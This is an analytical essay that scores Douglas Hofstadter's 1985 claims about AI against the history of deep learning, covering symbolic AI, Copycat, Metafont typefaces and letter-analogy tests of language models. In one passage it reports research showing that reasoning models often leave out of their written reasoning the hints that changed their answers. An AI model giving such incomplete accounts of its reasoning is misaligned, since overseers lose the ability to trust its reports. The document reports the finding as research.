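# Douglas Hofstadter's 1985 claims about what AI needs, judged against deep learning

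## What the 1985 book claimed and how its claims can be scored

Douglas Hofstadter (born 1945) is an American cognitive scientist at Indiana University with a doctorate in physics. He became famous with *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a Pulitzer Prize-winning book about self-reference, formal logic and minds. In several chapters of *Metamagical Themas: Questing for the Essence of Mind and Pattern* (1985), he argued that artificial intelligence (AI) built on explicit rules would fail, and that a mind has to arise from great numbers of small unconscious processes. Engineers have since built powerful AI without writing out rules for thought, but they used a method he did not propose, so judging how far he was right takes some care.

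### The book and its dates

The title *Metamagical Themas* is an anagram of "Mathematical Games", the column that Martin Gardner had written for *Scientific American* since 1957. Hofstadter's column alternated with Gardner's during 1981, ran monthly from January 1982 to July 1983, and ended with a follow-up that September. According to the jacket text, reproduced on Cut the Knot's page about the book, the 33 essays comprise all 26 columns and seven other pieces. Hofstadter added postscripts, many of them taken up with letters from readers. The subjects range from Rubik's Cube and Chopin to the nuclear arms race, but according to the jacket text, the book is mainly about how people perceive and think. The jacket text also mentions strategies for making machines that "perceive, create, and feel".

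Most of the chapters on AI are in "Spirit and Substrate", the fifth of the book's seven parts. Some began as Scientific American columns, which the magazine lists under their original titles. These include a coffeehouse conversation on the Turing test (1981), a piece on whether computers could understand analogy (September 1981) and one on whether inspiration could be mechanized (September 1982).

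Other chapters never ran in the magazine. "Waking Up from the Boolean Dream, or, Subcognition as Computation", his most direct attack on the AI of the day, goes back to a technical report with the same subtitle, Hofstadter's *Artificial Intelligence* (1982), which Indiana University's computer science department issued that November. The journal *Visible Language* published an essay on typefaces and the letter "A" in autumn 1982, and the university issued it as a report, Hofstadter's *Metafont, Metamathematics and Metaphysics* (1982), in December. The philosophy journal *Synthese* printed a dialogue on the meaning of the word "I" that year.

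Most of the 1985 book's claims date from 1981 and 1982, and Hofstadter added second thoughts a year or two later. Backpropagation, the technique that makes it practical to train large neural networks, became widely known only in 1986.

### The AI of the early 1980s

When Hofstadter wrote, the dominant approach was symbolic AI, in which a program manipulates explicit symbols by following written rules. A typical example was MYCIN, a 1970s Stanford program that used several hundred if–then rules to identify bacterial infections and choose antibiotics. Specialists supplied the knowledge, programmers wrote it as rules, and the program chained the rules together to reach a conclusion.

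Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of the field, gave the best-known statement of the theory behind this approach in their Turing Award lecture. *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (Newell and Simon, 1975) defines a physical symbol system as one that contains symbols, which are physical patterns, and combines them into larger structures called expressions. The system also has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. An expression designates an object if the system can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on it. The system interprets an expression when it carries out a process that the expression designates. This definition closely matches an ordinary computer, and matches Lisp even more closely. Lisp was the preferred programming language in AI, and Hofstadter wrote three columns about it.

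Newell and Simon then put forward the physical symbol system hypothesis, which holds that being such a system is both necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. They meant "necessary" in the sense that any generally intelligent system will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system, and "sufficient" in the sense that any large enough physical symbol system can be organized to show general intelligence. They took general intelligence to have the same scope as human action, within some limits of speed and complexity.

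Newell and Simon had high hopes for the physical symbol system hypothesis and compared it to the cell doctrine in biology and the germ theory of disease. In 1980 Newell went further, claiming that human beings are themselves physical symbol systems and that this is how mind enters the physical universe. Port excerpted the passage for students at Indiana in *'Physical Symbol Systems' and Human Cognition*. But Newell and Simon granted that the hypothesis could be false and that only evidence about the natural world could settle it.

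Hofstadter used the term "Boolean dream", after the nineteenth-century logician George Boole, for the hope that rules of logic applied to symbols can capture thought. He instead placed the source of thought in subcognition, the fast, unconscious processes beneath conscious thinking.

Newell and Simon wrote that their hypothesis goes far beyond the point that a universal machine can carry out any computation that someone can specify, because it makes a specific claim about the architecture of intelligent systems. Later evidence can therefore count against it, even though every neural network in use runs on a digital computer, which is more or less a physical symbol system. Hofstadter's quarrel with symbolic AI was also about architecture. He wrote programs for ordinary computers and had no objection to the hardware.

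### What deep learning is

Deep learning means training neural networks of many layers by adjusting their numerical weights to reduce error on data. A network consists of simple units, loosely inspired by nerve cells. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products together with a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

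The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. For a picture, the first inputs are the brightness values of the pixels, and the last outputs are scores for labels such as "dog" and "teapot".

At the start the weights are random and the scores worthless. The programmer chooses a loss L, a single number that measures how wrong the network is on a batch of examples. Backpropagation, an application of the chain rule of calculus, gives the slope of L with respect to every weight. Gradient descent then moves each weight a little way downhill:

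w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small step size. After many such steps the loss is low, and if training has gone well, the network also does well on examples that were not in its training data. People write the training procedure and choose the data without writing a rule for what a dog looks like.

In the 2012 ImageNet competition, programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million labelled examples. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a deep network, later known as AlexNet, with some 60 million weights. The organizers counted an answer as wrong if the correct label was not among a program's five best guesses. AlexNet's error rate was 15.3 per cent, and the runner-up's was 26.2 per cent. This result led nearly everyone in computer vision to switch to deep networks within a few years.

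Hofstadter knew of early work in this line. *The Copycat Project* (Hofstadter, 1984), a memo on his analogy-making program, compares the program's use of controlled randomness with a method that Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski had published the year before, and calls the resemblance between the two families of programs "more than superficial". He could hardly have known what scale would do. The blog post *Metamagical Themas, 40 Years Later* (2022) notes that he wrote before AI turned to statistical methods in the 1990s and 2000s and to deep learning around 2012. According to the post, probably no one could have made neural networks work on the computers of 1983, and it is hard to foresee the qualitative changes that come with going from 30 adjustable parameters to a billion.

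Two later developments, the transformer and the large language model, matter for Hofstadter's claims about language and thought. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a network design for sequences such as text. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes three lists of numbers for each: a query, a key and a value. In a language model, the network compares a token's query with the keys of that token and the ones before it. The better a key matches, the more of its token's value the network mixes in. The meaning of "bank" can therefore depend on a "river" forty words earlier. Most large language models are transformers. Developers first train them to predict the next token over enormous amounts of text, then usually train them further to answer questions and carry out tasks.

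The second step was to have models write out long chains of intermediate reasoning before answering. Starting with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024, developers trained models to do this with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that reach a correct result. This makes the contrast with symbolic AI less clear, because the intermediate text is a growing collection of symbols on which the model's next steps depend, rather like what Newell and Simon described. But the model still selects each token using trained weights, which no programmer wrote as rules.

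### The claims

Seven claims from the book can be compared with this history, but some of their terms need defining. Statistical emergence is orderly high-level behaviour that arises from many small events, none of which contains a rule for it. A fluid concept has blurred edges and can stretch, or give way to a related concept, to fit the situation. Self-watching means that a program monitors its own activity, for instance to notice when it is repeating itself.

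| Claim | Kind | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Rules are not enough | Requirement | A generally intelligent program made of hand-written rules |
| Mind emerges statistically | Requirement | A humanlike mind whose thinking a program directs from the top |
| Concepts must be fluid | Requirement | Humanlike understanding with sharp-edged, fixed concepts |
| No fixed set of parameters spans a letter | Impossibility | One finite set of parameters whose settings yield every recognizable "A" |
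| Thought brings emotion | Consequence | A system that thinks as people do and has no emotions |
| A mind must watch itself | Requirement | A humanlike mind that does not monitor its own activity |
| Human-level AI is far off | Forecast | Its arrival well ahead of his timetable |

### How to score them

Hofstadter's most famous wrong prediction shows why the scoring needs rules. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* he speculated that there might be programs that could beat anyone at chess, but that "they will not be exclusively chess programs". They would have general intelligence and be as temperamental as people, and one might turn down a game out of boredom and suggest talking about poetry.

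The computer scientist Ernest Davis looked back at this passage after Deep Blue, IBM's chess machine, lost a match to the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The machine could beat almost anyone, but it could not have said whether a bishop on a black square would ever stand on a white one. Davis's *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* therefore called the prediction thoroughly disproved. But he also argued that in a deeper sense the match proved Hofstadter right, because Hofstadter's real subject was the ability to step outside a game and view it from a higher level, and Kasparov had won by doing just that, finding and exploiting the machine's weaknesses. Davis added that the essential point would remain even if a later program overcame this advantage. Deep Blue won the rematch in May 1997.

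Davis may well be right about the value of abstraction. But his defence would hold whoever won the match, so it doesn't support the prediction, which was about what kind of program could win. The first rule is therefore to judge each claim by its wording rather than its spirit. The chess prediction gets no verdict here because it belongs to the 1979 book. The idea that a capable program would have moods returns in 1985, in the claim that thought brings emotion, and this report judges that claim by its own wording.

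Scoring the wording also means judging Hofstadter's claim that written rules would fail separately from his claim about what would succeed, since he could be right about the first and wrong about the second. The success of neural networks does not by itself confirm the mechanisms he had in mind.

A second rule is to distinguish what a humanlike mind needs from what high performance needs. Newell and Simon defined intelligence as behaviour that suits a system's ends and adapts to its surroundings, whereas Hofstadter wanted programs that solve problems as people do. In the Copycat memo he explained why an earlier program of his did not copy a feature of Hearsay II, a speech-recognition system from Carnegie Mellon University that kept several rival readings of the same stretch of sound in play at once. One reason was that rival readings of different parts multiply into an unmanageable number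 of combinations. The other was that he thought people cannot hold several rival structures built from the same pieces in mind at the same time. An engineer who cared only about recognizing speech could ignore the second reason. So a machine that plays superb chess or writes good prose does not refute a claim about what a humanlike mind requires, unless there is some reason to think the machine has such a mind.

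The chapters on the Turing test and the word "I" are dialogues whose characters disagree. A character's statement counts as Hofstadter's own claim only if he endorses it in his own voice, in a postscript or another essay. Otherwise, the verdict applies only to the character's statement.

Each claim receives one of four verdicts. A claim has held up if the evidence through 2026 agrees with it as worded, and partly held up if one separable part has survived and another has not. It is overturned if a working system or an event contradicts it. It is open if the evidence cannot yet decide, as may happen when the answer depends on whether a machine feels anything. A single humanlike mind that lacked a supposedly necessary ingredient would overturn the claim that minds require it, but no number of successful systems with the ingredient would prove the claim. "Held up" is therefore a weaker verdict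 for such a claim than for a dated forecast, which can be checked once the date has passed.

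## Thought from many small processes instead of rules

"Waking Up from the Boolean Dream" came out in 1983 under its technical title in *The Study of Information*. With the subtitle, "Subcognition as Computation", Hofstadter was replying to the many AI researchers of the time who described cognition as computation. They believed that thinking meant running a program, and that anyone who wrote down the right steps would have captured it. Hofstadter agreed that computation goes on in the head, but he placed it a level lower, in subcognition.

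### The argument of the essay

George Boole meant the title of his 1854 book on logic, *The Laws of Thought*, fairly literally. Newell would not have accepted the label of Boolean dreamer. In *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, Newell (1983) noted that Boole's successors soon stopped using logic to describe thinking and used it instead to study the foundations of mathematics, a change complete by the time of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. But Hofstadter's complaint was about what a symbol is, and it didn't depend on anyone believing that people reason in syllogisms.

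In a Lisp program, the symbol CHAIR is a passive token. It may carry a list of properties, but it does nothing until another part of the program looks it up, copies it or compares it with another token. French and Thomas (2015), in *Interactive Effects of Explicit Emergent Structure*, recall that in symbolic AI around 1980, such properties stayed the same whether someone was sitting on the chair, standing on it to reach a shelf or holding off a lion with it, and were not based on what neurons do.

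Hofstadter wanted active symbols, meaning concepts that are patterns of activity and trigger other patterns. He compared the brain to an ant colony, as he had in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. A single ant follows scent trails and reacts to the ants it meets. Teams form and dissolve through these encounters, and the colony finds food and moves workers where they are needed, although no ant has a plan of the whole. In the brain, neurons correspond to the ants, and short-lived teams of firing neurons correspond to the symbols. The brain, in his account, is the medium in which symbols trigger one another, with no central program manipulating them.

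*An active symbols theory of chess intuition* (2005) later applied the contrast to chess. Conventional chess programs have an inference engine that pushes tokens through a search, while masters perceive familiar groups of pieces and gradually build a picture of the pressures in a position.

According to *Does the Eye Know Calculus?*, Hofstadter believed that thinking takes place at a completely different level from computation. For example, every nerve cell in effect adds up its inputs, but a person can't draw on that ability to add two four-digit numbers and may need pencil and paper. The rules that a person recites while adding, such as "carry the one", don't have to exist anywhere among the cells either.

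Simon held that everything of interest in cognition happens above the level of 100 milliseconds, about the time it takes to recognize your mother. He treated recognition as an elementary step and thought the science lay in how such steps combine over seconds and minutes, as when someone talks through a logic puzzle. He saw no end to what programmers could do this way, and Staples (1983), in *Computer Intelligence*, quotes him as finding "no discernible limits" to the range of things that people can program computers to do. Hofstadter reversed Simon's claim, saying that everything of interest happens below 100 milliseconds, and he thought recognition itself needed explaining.

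The speed of nerve cells supports Hofstadter's side. A nerve cell takes a few milliseconds to respond, so 100 milliseconds leave time for only a few dozen responses in a row. To recognize a face that quickly, the brain must use a short chain of steps, with enormous numbers of cells working in parallel, rather than a long chain of inferences. AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 image competition, works similarly, passing a photograph through only eight layers of weights to produce a label. But this time limit doesn't apply to a proof that takes a mathematician a month, so Simon had a point there, and both men went too far in saying "everything."

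Hofstadter put his position more bluntly to the *New York Times*, in a piece from about 1983 that imatfaal (2013) quoted on a science forum. He believed that AI would match neither the level nor the type of human intelligence unless researchers turned it upside down and made it "100 percent bottom-up". This claim goes further than the argument about symbols requires, because it covers how capable a machine can be as well as how humanlike, and "100 percent" rules out combining bottom-up methods with others.

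### How order can come from small events

In his own programs, Hofstadter tried to get statistical emergence from "codelets", small pieces of code that each do one minor job, such as noticing that two neighbouring letters are the same. He explained in the 1984 Copycat memo that the program picks codelets at random, with a probability proportional to the "urgency" it has assigned to each. If three codelets are waiting, with urgencies of 6, 3 and 1, their chances of running next are 60, 30 and 10 per cent. If the proportions stay the same over twenty picks, the program will tend to spend most of its effort on the most promising line, but there is an 88 per cent chance that it will try the least promising one at least once (1 − 0.9²⁰). The division of effort among rival ideas emerges from many small random choices rather than from an explicit rule.

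A neural network gets its tolerance for odd cases by a different route, through weighted sums. Take a single unit that has to judge whether an animal is a bird. It receives three cues, each 1 if present and 0 if absent. Feathers have a weight of 1.5, a beak has a weight of 1, flight has a weight of 1, and the constant (the bias) is −2. The logistic function squeezes the total into a number between 0 and 1:

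output = 1 / (1 + e^−(1.5·feathers + beak + flight − 2))

A robin has all three cues, so its total is 1.5 and the output is 0.82. A penguin lacks flight, so its total is 0.5 and the output is 0.62, which is lower but still favors "bird". A written rule that requires feathers, a beak and flight rejects the penguin.

A defender of rules could fairly reply that, if an output above 0.5 counts as "bird", this unit does exactly what the rule "feathers, and either a beak or flight" would do. Symbolic programs could also handle partial evidence. MYCIN, the medical program of the 1970s, attached a degree of certainty to each of its conclusions. But three cues have only eight combinations, so an expert can go through them all. Twenty have more than a million, and AlexNet took in about 150,000 numbers for every photograph. Nobody can write rules for that many inputs, or choose the weights by hand. The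 big practical difference between the two approaches turned out to be that networks learn their weights from examples.

### Hand-written rules against learned weights

One of the earliest public tests concerned the English past tense. Children form "walked" and "jumped" correctly long before anyone teaches them to add -ed. In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a small network on verbs paired with their past tenses, and it came to behave much as if it followed the rule. As French and Thomas put it, the system needed no explicit rule. Steven Pinker and Alan Prince replied two years later that the network broke down on many unfamiliar verbs in ways no child does. For "mail" it produced "membled", whereas a stored rule would have worked for any verb.

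The evidence of the 1980s was mixed, and it stayed that way for some time. In his introduction to Minsky's *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy* (1990), Patrick Winston of MIT could still write that some researchers who wanted a simple, compact explanation of intelligence hoped neural networks would soon overtake symbol manipulation.

Researchers also gave the rule-based approach a long and fair test. In 1984 Douglas Lenat began Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand in a formal language, and over the next four decades his team entered millions of assertions. Cyc had commercial uses, but it never became generally intelligent. Language models now answer everyday questions far better than Cyc ever did, although their developers entered no such facts by hand.

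Chess gives a cleaner comparison because the two methods competed directly. In 2017 Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, a leading conventional engine that judged positions by features people had chosen. *chess as the model game* describes how AlphaZero had learned its own features by playing itself for four hours. AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. Some players objected to the match conditions, but in 2020 Stockfish's developers added a neural network to judge positions.

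The claim that rules are not enough has held up. No one has made a generally intelligent program out of hand-written rules, and the field has largely stopped trying. Chess doesn't support the "100 percent" version, though. AlphaZero's engineers gave it the rules of the game and a procedure for searching ahead through possible moves, and this kind of search was central to Newell and Simon's idea of intelligence. Learning replaced the human expert's judgement of which positions are good.

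### Learning and scale

Hofstadter's own programs learned very little. Copycat's designers supplied all the permanent knowledge described in the Copycat memo, which includes the order of the alphabet, ways of building groups of letters, abstract concepts such as repetition and succession, the links between these concepts, and links between links. Hofstadter wrote that he and his colleagues had formulated what they took to be the most fundamental concepts of their miniature world, and he cited psychological research as support for their intuitions. People also wrote the small procedures called codelets, although the program's resulting behaviour could still surprise them.

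Hofstadter was deliberately moving away from scale. The memo describes how he spent years narrowing the question of what makes a good analogy to ever smaller domains, until only the alphabet remained. He compared the result to the physicist's ideal gas, which never occurs in nature but shows the laws of real gases in a pure form. This is a quite defensible way to study analogy, but it was the wrong route to capable machines, because the abilities of deep networks depend on millions of examples and enough adjustable weights to absorb them, which a tiny domain leaves out.

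Many AI researchers neglected learning at the time. Newell wrote that work on it had declined within AI once the field separated from pattern recognition, the engineering discipline of sorting images and signals into classes. He explained that this work was hard to restart because a researcher had to invent both a space of possible programs and a learner to explore it, and either could fail. By the late 1970s many researchers had chosen collections of if–then rules as the kind of program to explore, so learning meant adding or altering a rule. Newell warned that if this was the wrong kind of program, the whole effort would be unproductive.

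Newell's history also briefly and accurately describes the alternative, which some of its supporters were already calling the new connectionism. Its networks had millions of elements working in parallel. The elements had modest powers and no symbols of their own, and they exchanged continuous signals. Newell expected the approach to become a substantial subfield but did not suggest that it would take over. Hofstadter was much more sympathetic to it, but he kept building his programs by hand.

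Hofstadter deserves credit for guessing that AI should start with perception, though he did not foresee deep learning. In the Copycat memo, he adopts the slogan "perception equals cognition" and recommends adapting techniques that work for vision and hearing, which many researchers regarded as peripheral. He treats reasoning, planning and language as abilities that would grow out of something more like perception. Deep networks succeeded in roughly that order, first with speech and images around 2012 and later with fluent language and extended reasoning.

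### Symbols that no programmer wrote

Another argument for symbolic AI was that even if a machine reached high-level reasoning without anyone writing its rules, the best explanation of what it does might still be symbolic. Nils Nilsson, a pioneer of symbolic AI at Stanford, predicted in 2007 that any such system able to prove theorems would be best explained by "symbols and logical reasoning".

Researchers have since found something like symbols inside language models. Yang, Campbell, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models short patterns of arbitrary words, such as A-B-A, and asked for the missing last item. They traced the answer to three groups of attention heads, the transformer components that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on. Heads in the early layers turn each word into something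 like a variable, based on its relation to the words before it. Heads in the middle layers predict which variable comes next, and heads in the late layers retrieve the word it stands for in that pattern. When the researchers interfered with these heads, the answers changed as this account predicts.

This partly supports both camps. Newell and Simon thought intelligence required variables that stand for whatever fills them, and critics said neural networks lacked them. But training produced these variables from numerical weights, and Hofstadter had always held that symbols are real and rest on something that is not symbolic. These symbols are less like ants than he imagined, because within a single pass through a transformer, activity runs only from input to output, and the patterns don't set one another off in loops. This fact about such networks would later surprise him.

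The loop comes back when a model writes out its reasoning, because the model then reuses what it has written. French and Thomas argued that it is not enough to ask how high-level structure emerges, because the structure may then act on the level that produced it. A stalagmite emerges from drops of water and does nothing further, but an explicit rule in a person's head can affect later processing. One of the two, a native speaker of English, noticed while teaching his son to read that a final "e" usually makes the vowel before it long. From then on he hesitated slightly over "give" and "gone", exceptions he had always pronounced without thinking. They found that the simple recurrent network, a design from 1990, formed clusters that reflected the organization of its input but made no explicit use of them in later processing.

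The most demanding case so far is a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) that its models proved the conjecture in October 2026. Within a day there was also a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Newell's history describes how some researchers in the late 1960s expected engines for logical deduction to sit at the centre of any general AI. But these engines treated all their statements alike, without regard to meaning, and the number of possible deductions grew so fast that they could solve only trivial problems. Real mathematics still seemed far away.

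Boole's laws have turned out to be much better for checking thought than for producing it, and the new proof uses logic for checking. Lean's checker is a purely symbolic system, and it needs no intuition because it only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. OpenAI used trained networks to find the steps, which the early engines had failed to do.

Nilsson's prediction is therefore about half right. Symbols and logic fully explain why the proof is valid, but not why the models tried one construction rather than any of the countless others the rules allow. The written reasoning is an unreliable guide to that choice. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39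 per cent.

Hofstadter's claim that a mind has to emerge statistically has partly held up. The most capable systems get their abilities from vast numbers of small numerical operations, none of which contains a rule for the result, and no one has achieved comparable breadth with a program directed from the top down. His demand for "100 percent bottom-up" has held up less well, at least as a condition for reaching the human level. Machines have reached that level in mathematics with a mixture of the two approaches, in which the small operations produce explicit steps that then guide later operations.

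## Flexible concepts, tested on letters and analogies

Hofstadter wanted his many small processes to produce fluid concepts, which adapt to the situation. In his 1982 essay on typefaces, he pointed out that Britain has no exact counterpart to the American First Lady. The monarch and the prime minister share the equivalent of the American president's role, and in 1982 both were women, so "wife" had to become "husband". A program that searches for the wife of the president of Britain finds nobody, whereas most people would soon have thought of Prince Philip or Denis Thatcher.

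He called this kind of replacement a slippage. Years later, in *Presidential Lectures*, he argued that all recognition involves some slippage, because no new case is identical to an old one. English speakers call the dry land behind a mountain range its rain shadow, and he suggested "snow shadow" for the green patch under a tree after a snowfall. Both terms drop light from the concept of a shadow but keep the idea of something blocking a flow.

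In his 1985 book, Hofstadter claims that a humanlike mind needs flexible concepts. He developed the idea in two small domains, typefaces and strings of letters, and researchers have since tried neural networks on both.

### Knobs for every "A"

Donald Knuth, a computer scientist at Stanford, wrote a system called Metafont that draws letters from numerical parameters, such as the width of a serif. To demonstrate it, he printed Psalm 23, changing 28 parameters slightly with each character, so the text began in an old-fashioned face with serifs and ended in a modern one without them. He also asked, in passing, whether anybody needed a font a quarter of the way between Baskerville and Helvetica. Hofstadter's reply, which became chapter 13 of the 1985 book, is largely about that remark.

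Hofstadter called the parameters "knobs" and pointed out that Knuth had chosen all 28 by studying a single typeface, Monotype Modern, so both ends of the psalm are variations on it. If someone who had never seen Helvetica chose knobs by studying Baskerville, no setting would produce Helvetica. To blend the two, a programmer has to find features that both versions of each letter share, and every intermediate setting must still produce that letter. Hofstadter thought a patient person might manage this for Baskerville and Helvetica. But he reasoned that if knobs could blend any two typefaces, all typefaces would have to share one universal set of knobs.

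He thought this absurd, and printed 56 capital A's to show why. Some have no crossbar and some have several, so "How wide is the crossbar?" has no answer that works for all of them. His reasoning has a gap, though, because a separate machine for each pair of typefaces would satisfy Knuth's remark.

Hofstadter's main claim was that no finite machine can produce every possible A and nothing but A's. Either requirement is easy to meet alone. A program that prints every pattern of dots on grids of every size will eventually print every A, along with every other image. A machine with one knob can print endless different A's and nothing else, but it will miss nearly all the other A's. He compared the two requirements to completeness and consistency in logic. Kurt Gödel had shown in 1931 that no consistent formal system can prove every truth about whole numbers. Hofstadter admitted that the comparison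 was a metaphor and that he could not prove his claim about letters.

He proposed replacing knobs with roles, such as "crossbar", "post" and "bowl", that many letters share. A stroke fills a role if its total score on several tests is high enough, even if it fails some of them. Similar letters such as h and k then compete as interpretations of the shape. The scoring is quite close to how a unit in a neural network adds up evidence, except that a network learns its tests from examples.

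### Sampson's objection

The linguist Geoffrey Sampson, in *Is Roman Type an Open-Ended System?* (1983), agreed that people can always invent new kinds of chair or waltz, but he thought some categories are closed. There are infinitely many colours, yet they all lie within a space whose limits depend on light and the human eye. The 56 A's came from display faces, which designers make for posters and headlines, and Sampson doubted that some of them were A's at all. Book faces are much more alike. He thought it reasonable for researchers to look for a large but finite set of variables that would generate all of them, much as linguists look for a grammar that generates all the sentences of English.

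Hofstadter answered that nobody can say where book faces end and display faces begin. Sampson had counted Helvetica as a book face, although printers mostly used it for display. The same designers make both kinds, and in a sober face they put their inventiveness into details such as how a stroke ends. Optima looks simple, but Hermann Zapf needed seven years to design it.

Hofstadter was right about the boundary, but that doesn't refute Sampson's point that no one can rule out a finite set of variables in advance. Red has no sharp boundary either, yet three numbers are enough to specify any shade of it. Knuth wrote to the journal that he had never meant to put all typefaces, or even all book faces, into one design.

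### Fonts as points on a map

Neural networks could read characters by 1989, when Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs trained one on handwritten postcodes. Networks that draw fonts came later. In a typical design, the network receives the name of a letter and a short list of coordinates for the font, which are random at first. It draws the letter, and gradient descent adjusts both the weights and the coordinates to bring the drawing closer to the real one. Similar fonts tend to end up near each other, because similar coordinates give similar drawings.

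Suppose each typeface has just two coordinates, with one typeface at (0.2, 0.9) and another at (0.8, 0.1). The point halfway between them is the average:

((0.2 + 0.8)/2, (0.9 + 0.1)/2) = (0.5, 0.5)

The network can draw an "a" for that point even though no designer made the typeface. Knuth's quarter of the way, starting from the first typeface, is the point (0.35, 0.7). Hofstadter had noted that computer animators had to specify by hand which point of one shape corresponded to which point of the other, but nobody specifies this for the network.

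In *Metamagical Themas, 40 Years Later*, Kevin Lacker considered the problem solved. He quoted Hofstadter's question about how all those typefaces could fit into one universal schema and answered, "nowadays we know how to do it." He thought 28 knobs were far too few, but that with enough data a network can fit millions or billions of parameters.

That explanation confuses a network's knobs with its weights. In 2016 the programmer Erik Bernhardsson trained a network on about 50,000 fonts and gave each font 40 coordinates. Those coordinates are the knobs, and 40 is not many more than Knuth's 28. The millions of parameters are the weights of the network that draws letters from the coordinates. Knuth had to write the program that did this job himself, whereas Bernhardsson's network learned how to do it from the fonts.

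Lacker is right about blending. Hofstadter challenged readers even to imagine a typeface halfway between the curly Magnificat and the blocky Stop, and a network that has learned both will draw one, though it may not look good. But blending known fonts doesn't produce every possible A. Hofstadter's example was Shatter, a version of Helvetica that looks like broken glass. Nobody would have thought to include a knob for it before seeing it, though anyone could add one afterward. Similarly, the network's range may not include a typeface that someone invents next year.

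Mike Zender (2026) argued in *Why Meta-Font Struck a Nerve*, an editorial published with a reprint of the essay, that the point still applies to AI because a machine starts from limited assumptions and a single target. This describes Metafont well, but it is a poor description of a network trained on thousands of fonts and a worse one of an image generator that can draw an A out of bamboo or bicycle parts.

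Hofstadter's claim that no fixed set of parameters can cover every form of a letter has partly held up. Neural networks have given unrelated typefaces a shared set of parameters, an idea he thought absurd. No one has built a machine that produces all A's and only A's, but the comparison with Gödel gives little reason to think such a machine impossible in principle. A grid of fixed size has only finitely many patterns, so a finite list of those readers accept as A's today must exist, even if no one could ever compile it. The better argument for Hofstadter's claim is that designers keep changing what readers will accept.

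### How Copycat answers a puzzle

If abc changes to abd, what does ijk change to? Almost everyone says ijl. Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell discuss a harder version in their 1995 account of Copycat: if aabc changes to aabd, what does ijkk change to? Replacing the last letter with its successor gives ijkl, but this seems crude because it breaks up the pair of k's. Many people let "letter" slip to "group of letters" and answer ijll. A few notice that the double a is on the left and the double k on the right, so they read the second string backwards and answer hjkk. The same reversal would turn ijk into hjk, which strikes people as bizarre because that puzzle gives no reason for it. Hofstadter and Mitchell use the word "pressure" for whatever in a situation makes a slippage reasonable.

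Copycat has three main parts:

- The Slipnet is a permanent network of about 60 concepts, including the letters, "successor", "leftmost" and "opposite". Short links join concepts that can easily replace each other.
- The Workspace holds the strings and whatever the program has noticed about them, such as groups of letters and "bridges" between corresponding parts.
- The Coderack holds the codelets that are waiting to run. Some only assess an idea, and others build or destroy structures in the Workspace.

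A discovery in the Workspace activates the matching concept in the Slipnet, and an active concept sends out codelets to look for more examples of itself. Links also have labels that are concepts. "Opposite" labels both the link between "left" and "right" and the one between "successor" and "predecessor". When "opposite" becomes active, both links get shorter and both slippages become more likely. Abstract concepts such as "opposite" lose activation slowly, so they influence the program for longer.

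A number called the temperature controls how random the program's choices are. It is high when the Workspace contains little order and falls as the structures there begin to fit together. Suppose one object deserves twice as much attention as another. At a middling temperature a codelet is twice as likely to choose it, at a high temperature the odds are nearly even, and at a low one the favourite almost always wins. A simple formula that behaves this way is:

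P(favourite) = 2^(1/T) / (2^(1/T) + 1)

With T at 4, 1 and 0.25, the favourite is picked 54, 67 and 94 per cent of the time. Language models use the same arithmetic to pick a token at random, but a person sets the temperature in advance, whereas Copycat adjusts its temperature according to how well its interpretation is going.

For xyz, Copycat finds the rule "replace the rightmost letter by its successor" but can't apply it, because Hofstadter deliberately gave z no successor. The temperature rises, and the program becomes more likely to break up what it has built. A codelet may then propose a bridge between a and z because they are the first and last letters of the alphabet. This bridge activates the concept "opposite". Right slips to left and successor to predecessor, so the rule becomes "replace the leftmost letter by its predecessor", and the answer is wyz.

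In Mitchell's runs, Copycat gave the more literal answer xyd far more often than wyz, but it usually ended at a lower temperature when it found wyz. She and Hofstadter realized only after building the program that the final temperature could serve as the program's own rating of its answer.

### Language models and reordered alphabets

In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave letter-string puzzles to GPT-3, a language model from 2020, without training it on such puzzles. GPT-3 matched or beat people on several kinds of analogy, according to *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, 2026). Webb and his colleagues took this as evidence of a general ability that had emerged from training on text.

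The models may have learned to solve Hofstadter's puzzles from the internet, where both the puzzles and the alphabet are common. In *Response* (2023), Damian Hodel and Jevin West tested GPT-3 on 50 examples of each type of puzzle using an invented alphabet, and its accuracy fell. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell ran a larger test for *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). They shuffled the alphabet or replaced it with symbols, and checked separately that the models understood the new order. Their study compared GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 136 people, according to *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026). People did about as well as they had with the ordinary alphabet, while all three models did much worse.

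*Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (2024) reports a similar result. It compared 42 children aged seven to nine with 62 adults and four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The children and adults could still solve the puzzles when they were written in Greek letters or invented symbols, but the models did worse.

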